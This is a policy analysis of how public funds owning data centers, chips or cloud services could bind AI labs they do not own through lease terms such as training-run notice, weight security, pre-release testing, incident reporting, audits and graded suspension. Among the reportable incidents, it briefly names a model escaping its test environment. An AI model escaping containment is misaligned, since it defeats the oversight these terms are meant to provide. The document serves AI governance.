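# Reaching AI developers a public fund does not own through publicly owned data centers, chips and cloud services

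## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

A public fund is an investment body, owned by a state or its citizens, that holds productive assets on their behalf. Examples include Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's petroleum revenues, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend out of oil money. Funds like these mostly hold financial assets, but a fund could also own the equipment companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI): data centers, the chips inside them, or a cloud service that rents the chips out over a network.

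A public fund that owns data centers, chips or cloud services signs a contract with each customer. The proposal is to write AI safety conditions into those contracts. Any lab that rents from the fund would have to accept the conditions, even if it is an "unowned developer", meaning an AI developer in which the fund has no stake that gives it a say.

Suppose a hypothetical lab called Tern AI rents a cluster of 50,000 chips from a public fund for two years. Besides the usual clauses on price, power and uptime, the lease requires Tern to tell the fund in advance about any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations and to protect its finished models to a named security standard. The fund owns no part of Tern and has no seat on its board. If Tern hides a run, the fund has only the remedies in the lease, which may go as far as cutting off Tern's access to the chips.

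No public fund is known to have signed a lease like this with an AI lab. The parts of the idea appear separately in writing on AI policy, one American presidential order and several proposals from 2026.

### Compute, models and layers of ownership

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. A stock of compute is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The size of a single job is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large job might achieve 40 percent of that. Both parties can therefore calculate before they sign that Tern's 50,000 chips would do about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the 10^26 line after some 58 days.

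Training produces a model by adjusting a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model performs well on its data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A lab can train in one place and serve its customers from another, so a clause about training runs does not affect a tenant that uses the fund's cluster only for inference.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds models at or near the highest current capability. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify these open-weight models without dealing with the developer or the owner of the data centers that developer rents.

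A fund could own any of several layers of this business:

- Land and power: the site, its grid connection and sometimes the generating plant.
- Buildings: powered and cooled halls, which a data center landlord leases to tenants that install and run their own chips.
- Chips: the processors, and the networking that joins them into a cluster.
- Cloud platforms: the service through which a cloud provider sells the use of its servers over a network.
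- Chip plants: the factories that make the processors.

The layer a public fund owns determines what it can withhold and from whom. A cloud provider can close an account. A landlord of bare buildings can end a lease, but the tenant owns the chips and may take them elsewhere. A chip plant usually has no contract with an AI lab, since its customers are mostly companies that design chips. The US government already owns part of a chipmaker. According to *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, it holds about 10 percent of Intel, which it bought with leftover grant money from the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law for semiconductor manufacturing. The stake makes the government Intel's largest shareholder but does not give it a lease with any AI developer.

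### Shares, law and contract

A state that wants to influence an AI lab can own shares in it, pass a law that binds it, or supply something it needs and attach conditions. The lease with Tern uses the third method.

Shares give a fund votes and, if it holds enough of them, board seats. This influence extends only to companies whose shares the fund owns, and it comes with a financial interest in the share price. Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), valued a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which gives the holder a reason to want the company to grow. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued in Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) that a government with equity attends less to the public interest and more to "ensuring that its investment pays off".

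Law applies to every company in the territory, whether or not the company wants anything from the state. For example, in November 2026 Norway's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) announced in *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026) that it aims to introduce a licensing scheme for data centers. The governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet) explains in *Norge trenger datasentre* that data centers' demand for power and grid capacity far exceeds what Norway can realistically build, and that licences would let the state set clearer requirements for how operators establish and run them. Those requirements would apply even to operators that rent from private landlords.

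A contract binds only the party that signs it, and that party signs because it wants the thing on offer. The closest real example is American and involves public land rather than a fund. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which dealt with building AI data centers on federal sites. The White House fact sheet, which The American Presidency Project keeps in its archive, has a passage on "Lease Obligations for Developers on Federal Sites" that the Departments of Defense and Energy would impose. PolicyRisk's summary of the order, under the same title, lists several. Private operators of frontier data centers on those sites had to:

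- meet technical security standards;
- sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the US standards agency NIST, on joint research and evaluations;
- give the government access to their models for national-security uses;
- report the investment behind the project.

The order can serve as a draft of what a public landlord might ask, but it isn't evidence that labs will agree to those terms. It also combines law and contract, since a president directed the departments but the terms would have bound developers only through their leases. They would not have applied to a lab that built on private land.

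So the contract route has a narrower reach than law, but it needs neither a shareholding nor a general statute on AI safety. It does not remove the conflict of interest that Chilson describes. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, has argued that a government cannot stay neutral toward AI companies it part-owns when it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The conflict is milder for a landlord, because rent does not rise with the tenant's share price, but a fund that depends on rent still has a reason to keep a large tenant happy.

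### The argument from compute governance

The idea of controlling AI through hardware comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy that treats computing capacity, or "compute", as a way to influence how companies develop and use AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield summarize the idea in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), which draws on a longer paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They give four reasons for thinking that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs.

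Compute is detectable. Training an advanced system takes thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, in data centers that use a lot of power, and a company can hardly buy or run them in secret. A fund already knows about its own tenants, so detectability helps it more with developers that rent elsewhere, whose large clusters are visible from outside.

Compute is excludable, meaning that its owner can give one user access and refuse another, because chips are physical goods. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because people can copy them. A lease with safety terms depends on excludability more than on any other property of compute. The fund can end Tern's access to the cluster, but it has no comparable way to take back a model that Tern has already copied to another site.

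Compute can also be measured. Engineers can state how many operations a chip performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with nearby chips, so a contract or statute can set a numerical threshold. Tern's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in the Biden administration's October 2023 reporting rule. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 operations.

Lastly, only a few companies design advanced chips, build the machines that manufacture them or run the factories, and at some steps there is only one. Heim and colleagues find that the provision of compute is also concentrated, though less so. This part of the argument applies least well to a public fund, because concentration helps a government that regulates the few suppliers, whereas a fund that buys data centers becomes one more supplier. The fund has leverage only if labs cannot easily get the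 same capacity elsewhere, which depends on how much of the total it holds.

Heim and colleagues also name three things that control of compute makes possible, and each has a counterpart in the lease. Visibility is knowing who is developing what, which the reporting clause supports. Allocation is deciding who gets capacity, which a landlord does whenever it picks a tenant. Enforcement is responding to a violation, which the fund can do by cutting off supply. They also discuss a form of public ownership in which a government, or an alliance of governments, could buy a large reserve of compute and release or hold back capacity to influence the pace of AI progress. But this would manage the total supply of compute, and it would work without any safety clauses in a contract.

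They acknowledge three limits. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so over time a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with that capability. Some powerful specialised models also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Finally, centralised control of compute could be abused by whoever has it, including governments. This is a real concern for a fund that is both a major landlord and an arm of the state. Their remedies include judicial review, public reporting and exempting small users. A threshold as high as Tern's would exempt small users almost automatically.

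### The wealth-fund proposals of 2026

Research on compute governance explains why an owner of hardware would have power over AI labs. The idea that the public should be an owner comes from a separate, mostly fiscal debate about who gets the profits of AI. Nearly all the proposals in that debate are for the public to own shares in companies.

President Donald Trump ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in February 2025, without citing AI as a reason. Officials later dropped the broader concept over worries about the national debt, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. The idea returned in 2026, this time tied to AI. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" as part of the package in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A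 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI. A portfolio that broad might well include owners of data centers, but the fund's stated purpose is to share returns with citizens.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, goes much further and is the main American proposal that would also bring infrastructure under partial public ownership. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, that gives the government half of every large AI company. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and that its first annual payment would be more than $1,000 a person.

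The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a definition that includes the frontier labs. "AI computing infrastructure" includes chips, servers and networking equipment. A site can count as an AI data center if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Axios concluded in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) that the government would end up with half of everything from Amazon to Nvidia, although the bill would first require such companies to split off their other businesses.

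Under this bill the fund would own part of the biggest American labs. The developers it did not own would be labs below the revenue threshold and perhaps foreign labs that the tax could not reach, and some of those would rent from cloud companies that the fund half owned. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on each company's board, with public safety among their goals. They could press a cloud company to put safety terms in its customer contracts. With half the votes, the fund could block a resolution but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. If several cloud providers adopted the same safety clause at the commission's urging, an opponent could argue that the commission had broken this rule.

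One financial objection to the bill applies less to infrastructure. The blogger Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay very small dividends, so a fund that wants cash must sell shares and lose the votes that came with them. A fund that owns a data center outright can collect rent in cash and keep the building, but it loses that rent if a tenant leaves over the safety terms.

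The Trump administration's discussions have been about voluntary stakes in AI companies. Semafor reported that in June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted any equity to seed Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. By October Trump had said only "I might," in an interview that Cameron quotes. One option that Reuters describes would copy the Intel deal by giving AI companies public money, which they need for their data centers, in exchange for equity. The public would then have helped pay for the servers and would own shares in the company that controls them, but it would not own the servers and lease them to the company.

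Direct ownership comes up more explicitly in Norway. The country's oil fund has well over $2 trillion invested in thousands of companies worldwide (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). In November 2026, *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?* (Haraldsen, 2026), a commentary in the Norwegian edition of Computerworld, took up a suggestion from Ishita Barua's book *Techbros* that the fund should invest at home in research, infrastructure and education. Haraldsen compares this with the decision to bring North Sea petroleum ashore, which forced Norwegian industry to develop new pipeline technology, and wants the value AI creates to stay in the country in the same way. Arbeiderpartiet would consider state ownership in data center projects of particular benefit to society.

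These arguments are made for industrial reasons, not to set safety terms for tenants. But Norway has no frontier developer of its own, so if its fund built clusters large enough for frontier training, the tenants would probably be foreign labs in which the fund held a small stake or none. The lease would then be its main means of influencing them.

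## Who rents computing power and what public owners hold

Lease terms bind only labs that rent computing power, so the proposal's reach depends on how much of their compute frontier developers rent and how much of that a public fund could supply. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI lab, formerly xAI) are part of companies that own huge numbers of chips. Sovereign funds have invested billions of dollars in data centers, but often as one of several investors, and the computing systems that governments run themselves are small compared with those frontier labs use.

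### What the five labs use

The research group Epoch AI tracks who makes, owns and uses AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of the five | Where the compute came from |
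|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | Parent company, with a little rented |
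| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | Parent company |

To convert other chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit operations each one can perform per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15. (The calculation for Tern AI's training run used half that speed because it assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise.)

Most of the estimates rest on indirect evidence, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how each was made. For every uncertain input, such as the share of Google's chips that DeepMind uses, the analysts choose a range of plausible values, and a computer draws from those ranges many times. Epoch AI uses the median result as the headline figure and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the estimate's range.

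OpenAI's figure is the better supported of the two renters' figures because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI spread each year's added power over the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services by the going rental price, which gave 1.64 million. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment, which Epoch AI considers 90 percent likely, or whole data centers with their cooling.

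Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to distort that number, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. The estimate has some independent support. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own Trainium chips at the end of 2025. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, while the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power capacity. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap.

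It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that about 3.4 million of them were operating, and that DeepMind used 46 percent of those, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. Meta also divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch's documentation describes the range for Meta's split as "pretty rough". The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI because nearly all of its chips were in two well-studied data centers in Memphis.

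Epoch AI released these estimates in September 2026, but they stop at December 2025, and total capacity has grown a lot since. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion. He also finds that its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which roughly triples each year. Anthropic's share of the five is therefore probably higher now than the 19 percent in the table.

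### Who owns the chips

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

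A public fund could own many chips and still have no frontier lab as a tenant, because frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Some of those were still waiting to be installed. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five frontier labs used 6.1 million of them, or 38 percent. Smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for biology, robotics and video probably use much of the rest.

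Some public money is also missing from the ownership data. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the company that controls them, even where a data center developer or outside investors own part of the facility through a joint venture. If a sovereign fund owned 40 percent of a data center that Meta controls, the whole site would appear under Meta. This convention is sensible for judging who can write terms into a contract, since the fund probably could not do so in that case.

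### Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers

American law required Anthropic to describe its main supply contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it in November. The disclosures show how tightly a lab that rents computing power can be tied to its existing suppliers.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's minimum payments after the November 2 amendment at $276.2 billion. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, in contracts that run until 2033, and $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches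 it and does not fix the breach, although it may also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

Press reports give several much larger totals because they count different things:

- **$542–567 billion.** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, combined $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027 with an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity due between 2028 and 2031.
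- **$475 billion, or up to $750 billion.** Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the lower figure for cloud purchases and the higher one to include leases of chips. Of the cloud purchases, at least $389.9 billion was for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.
- **$900.9 billion.** This is the company's own total for purchase and lease obligations of every kind, most of them for computing, in the amendment of November 10. Payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The previous amendment had put it at $895.4 billion.

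The $276.2 billion is the most useful figure here because it counts only what Anthropic must pay cloud providers regardless of use. The company's own total of $895.4 billion is much less firm. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of it was for arrangements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site.

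Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. A public fund that offered Anthropic a cheaper cluster could not take over much of this business, because Anthropic would have to pay Google and Amazon anyway. The fund would be competing to supply the additional computing power Anthropic needs as it grows.

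But there is room for a newcomer. About $5.0 billion of that quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this purchase to the company's move from a second-quarter profit to a third-quarter loss. A lab that pays a premium for half of its compute needs more than its long-term suppliers can deliver on time, so a fund with a finished cluster would have capacity to sell it.

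Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Forlini quotes the company's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from how it uses their servers. A public fund with no AI lab of its own would not have that conflict. Anthropic has responded by starting to lease chips and buildings more directly, which reduces its need for any cloud provider, public or private.

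Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, which rents computing power from them. Zinner reports that Amazon may hold up to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google up to 14.99 percent, although either investor can waive its own limit. Google's latest purchase was about $10 billion of non-voting shares. Its position as a supplier therefore depends on its contract with Anthropic, much as a public fund's would if it held no shares.

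### How much of the frontier a lease would cover

Coverage is the share of frontier AI development that a set of terms binds. A workload-only term applies only to work done on the public owner's hardware, so its coverage depends on where each lab does its work:

Coverage = Σ (s × r × f)

The sum is over all frontier developers, where s is a developer's share of frontier compute, r is the fraction of its compute that it rents, and f is the fraction of that rented compute that comes from the fund.

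Suppose that frontier compute means the 6.13 million H100-equivalents that the five labs used in December 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic rent all of their compute and the other three rent none, and that the fund supplies a quarter of what each renter uses. Coverage is then 12 percent, with 7.1 percentage points from OpenAI (0.284 × 1 × 0.25) and 4.9 from Anthropic (0.194 × 1 × 0.25). If the fund supplied all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, coverage would still be only 48 percent, because the two labs account for 2.93 million of the 6.13 million units.

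The fund need not supply both labs equally. Half of Anthropic's compute and none of OpenAI's would give coverage of just under 10 percent, while half of OpenAI's and none of Anthropic's would give 14 percent. (A company-wide term, which binds everything the customer does, would count all of a lab's compute as soon as it rented anything from the fund.)

These results are uncertain because Epoch AI's estimates are. If the errors in the five figures are independent, the renters' share has a 90 percent range of roughly 39 to 56 percent, and a fund with a quarter of their business would cover about 10 to 14 percent. The results also depend on which developers are counted. Adding another million H100-equivalents for labs outside the five, none of it rented from the fund, would lower the fund's coverage from 12 percent to about 10 percent.

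The assumption that the other three labs rent nothing was nearly true in December 2025 but is becoming less so. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta's lab was then renting about 91,000 H100-equivalents, 9 percent of its total. Counting those would raise the ceiling from 48 to 49 percent. But Meta had also signed or reportedly signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year once fully running. At the rental price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, about $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Google has also begun to rent from SpaceX. If the labs inside big companies keep outgrowing their parent companies' data centers, an owner renting out computing power may be able to reach more of the frontier in 2027 than these figures suggest.

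Some clauses would cover only part of the 12 percent. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, so if Anthropic did the same, a clause about research and training would cover only about 6 percent. A clause like Tern's, which applies to single training runs above 10^26 operations, would cover less than that. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of its released models.

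Microsoft also runs inference on OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total. If Microsoft rented servers from a public fund to do this, the fund would have a contract with Microsoft but not with OpenAI.

A quarter of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic used in December 2025 is about 733,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly fifteen clusters the size of Tern's. Providing that much with chips like those the two labs were using would take a little over 800 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting it at the price used above for Meta would cost about $8.6 billion a year.

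The fund would also have to keep building. According to forecasts that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026. If the fund stopped at 733,000 units while all five labs quadrupled theirs, its coverage would drop from 12 percent to 3 percent within a year, even if every tenant stayed and kept to its terms.

### What public owners hold

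Public investors already have a good deal of money in AI infrastructure. Whitehead (2026), in *Asian and Gulf Capital Is Funding North America's Compute Build*, reports that sovereign funds, pension funds, banks and insurers from Asia and the Gulf are financing a growing amount of North American capacity. But to impose safety terms, a public investor needs a say over the contract with the customer, which a minority stake usually does not provide.

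Norway's oil fund, an extreme case, owns roughly 1 percent of each of the big American technology companies. One percent of the chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times Tern's cluster. The oil fund can vote at the companies' annual meetings and sell its shares, but it has no part in their negotiations with OpenAI or Anthropic.

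Kuwait's sovereign fund has a more direct holding. In June 2026 the Kuwait Investment Authority, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra launched Helix Digital Infrastructure, which will develop large sites for AI. According to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026), Helix has more than $10 billion in committed capital, and Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, will lead it. As one of four founding partners, the Kuwaiti fund could press for safety terms in Helix's customer contracts, but it would have to persuade the others or hold a veto under their agreement. Nvidia might be reluctant, because it sells chips to many of the companies that such terms would bind.

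The $10 billion is about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. This comparison somewhat understates what Helix could supply, because capital pays for buildings and equipment that last for years and that a company can borrow against. Still, Helix would need to raise far more to supply a quarter of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Even a public owner with a large majority stake may have no direct contract with AI labs. In October 2024 the American data center company Equinix announced a joint venture of more than $15 billion with GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension savings. GIC and CPP Investments were each to own 37.5 percent and Equinix 25 percent. The venture builds data centers for very large customers, chiefly cloud companies that bring their own servers. With three-quarters of the equity, the two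 public investors might be able to insist on a safety clause in the venture's contracts, but it would bind the cloud company, not the labs that use its servers. The cloud company would have to write a matching clause into its own contracts with those labs.

Saudi Arabia's Humain is much closer to the arrangement in the proposal. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched the company in May 2025 to build data centers, sell cloud services and develop AI models, so a public fund controls the business that deals with customers. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a data center of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. If they equipped 500 megawatts with chips like those OpenAI was using at the time, the site would hold about 450,000 H100-equivalents, almost three-quarters of the computing power xAI used in December 2025. A state-owned company would then supply a large part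 of one frontier developer's computing power. The supply of chips still depends on the United States, which in November also authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met American security and reporting requirements.

Governments have the most control over their own research computers. A public laboratory or university runs the machine, decides who may use it and can remove a user who breaks the rules. The table compares some of the largest of these computers with Humain's authorised chips, using approximate conversions based on 8-bit speed.

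| Public computer or cloud | Who runs it | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | University of Bristol | 5,400 | 0.2% |
| JUPITER, Germany | Jülich research center | 24,000 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan, United States | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 44,000 | 1.5% |
| Humain, chips authorised in November 2025 | Humain | 88,000 | 3% |
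| Solstice, United States (announced October 2025) | Argonne National Laboratory, with Oracle and Nvidia | 250,000 | 9% |

El Capitan mainly runs simulations for the American nuclear weapons programme, so it has no capacity for commercial tenants. Isambard-AI and JUPITER serve researchers, who apply for time on them. Solstice would be much larger, at about a third of the 733,000 units in the coverage example, but the Department of Energy planned it for science rather than as a cloud for AI companies.

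These machines are large enough for some kinds of frontier work. JUPITER could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months at the 40 percent efficiency assumed for Tern's cluster, but Jülich would have to turn away all its other users during that time.

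## Safety terms a public owner could write into its contracts

The lease with Tern AI has two safety terms: advance notice of large training runs and a security standard for finished models. A public owner could add six more, drawn from existing government contracts and writing on AI regulation: identity checks, safety testing before release, incident reports, outside audit, matching duties for subtenants, and suspension in stages.

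Several of these terms began as proposals for regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments require notice of frontier training runs, stronger security, reports on how data centers use their chips, and independent tests before release. A public fund could write the same requirements into a lease, but it would need staff or a partner agency able to interpret what the labs sent.

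### Eight possible terms

A public owner could check a lab's identity before signing a contract. The lab would name its owners and directors, describe the work it plans to do, and report any changes later. The owner could then compare these details with sanctions lists. The check is meant to stop a hostile state or a criminal group from renting a large cluster through a front company. It would reveal little about a lab as well known as OpenAI, so it matters mostly for new companies and subtenants. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offered land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for AI data centers, had a demanding version that required bidders to be majority American-owned, disclose their foreign connections and report any change within 15 business days.

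A notice term would require the lab to tell the owner about any training run it expects to pass a compute threshold, including the start date, the expected size and the plan for testing the model. Without such notice, a government may first hear of a dangerous model when the lab announces it. Belfield suggests that the lab could later be required to provide a risk assessment as well, a structured document arguing that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already make this kind of safety case for their plants.

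The clause should count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they are run. If it counts only those on the fund's cluster, Tern could do 6 × 10^25 operations there and the same number elsewhere, and so train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations without crossing the threshold. The clause should also say whether the total includes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model generates many practice answers and learns from their scores.

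A security standard protects the model's weights from theft. This matters particularly for a lease, because its terms don't bind a thief who copies the weights. The lab puts the protections in place, and the owner receives a certificate or an assessor's report. A common scale, from the research organisation RAND, runs from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met SL3, the level likely to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A fund that had demanded SL3 on the first day of a lease would have had no eligible tenants, so a deadline for reaching each level is more realistic. The fund would also take on security duties, because whoever runs the building controls the doors and the guards.

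Safety testing addresses harm from the model itself, such as help with building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A weak clause would require the lab to share its own test results. A stronger one would give an outside body access to the model before release, and the strongest would make the lab wait for approval, as Belfield's proposal eventually would. Investment managers are poorly placed to judge such tests, so the clause would probably name a specialist agency to do so, and the fund would receive a summary. A clause that applies only at release would leave a gap, because a lab can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it.

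A lease could require the lab to report safety incidents within a fixed time, so that the owner can secure its own systems and warn others. Incidents would include stolen weights, a model that gets out of its test environment, and a failed safeguard that leads to injury. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A lease that copied the state's definitions would add almost no work for a lab already reporting under that law, and it would let the owner cut computing capacity if the lab failed to report.

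All these duties depend on honest reporting, so an outside audit checks what the lab reports. The lab opens its records to an independent firm, and the owner receives the firm's opinion without seeing the lab's secrets. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would give no weight to a federally funded company's own statement that it had complied. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would require unemployment-insurance wage records to support claims about jobs, for example. For a training notice, the equivalent evidence would be records of chip use that the lab did not produce itself.

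A tenant could escape most of these terms by passing its capacity to someone else, so the lease should require the tenant to include the same duties in every sublease. This requirement, called a flow-down clause, is routine in government contracts. The lease should also entitle the owner to a list of subtenants and let it refuse any of them. At Oak Ridge, no tenant could sublet without the Department of Energy's written approval, and a possible anti-kickback clause would have required the tenant to include its substance in all subcontracts.

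Finally, graded suspension lets the owner respond to a minor breach. An owner whose only remedy is to end the lease will probably overlook a late report. An owner with graded remedies can send a warning, then limit the size of new jobs, then stop new training while the lab continues to serve its customers, and end the lease only if all this fails. The Oak Ridge document had a simple form of this for security risks. The department could require the tenant to reduce the risk, and could terminate the lease if significant risks remained. Enforcing such terms against a large tenant is harder than drafting them.

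### What different owners can ask for

An owner of land or buildings can put all eight terms in a lease, but it can observe little of the computing done there. It can ask for certificates, enter the site and read the electricity meter. A cloud operator also controls accounts and allocates chips, so it can log and limit use.

| Term | Landowner or building landlord | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
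| Identity checks | Checks the tenant; relies on the tenant to check its customers | Checks every account holder |
| Notice of training runs | Receives a written notice; can compare it with power use | Can compare the notice with logs of chip use |
| Security of weights | Asks for a certificate; inspects doors, guards and cabling | Also controls part of the network and login system |
| Testing before release | Receives a summary from the testing body | Can also give the testers capacity on the cluster |
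| Incident reports | Depends on the tenant's report | Has alarms of its own |
| Outside audit | Receives an opinion; can let the auditor into the building | Can also give the auditor usage records |
| Duties for subtenants | Approves each sublease | Can also give each subtenant a separate account |
| Graded suspension | Sends notices, then ends the lease | Can cap job sizes or suspend part of the service |

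A fund that leases out chips but lets the tenant run them falls between the two columns. It knows exactly how much hardware the tenant has, but it may have no logs.

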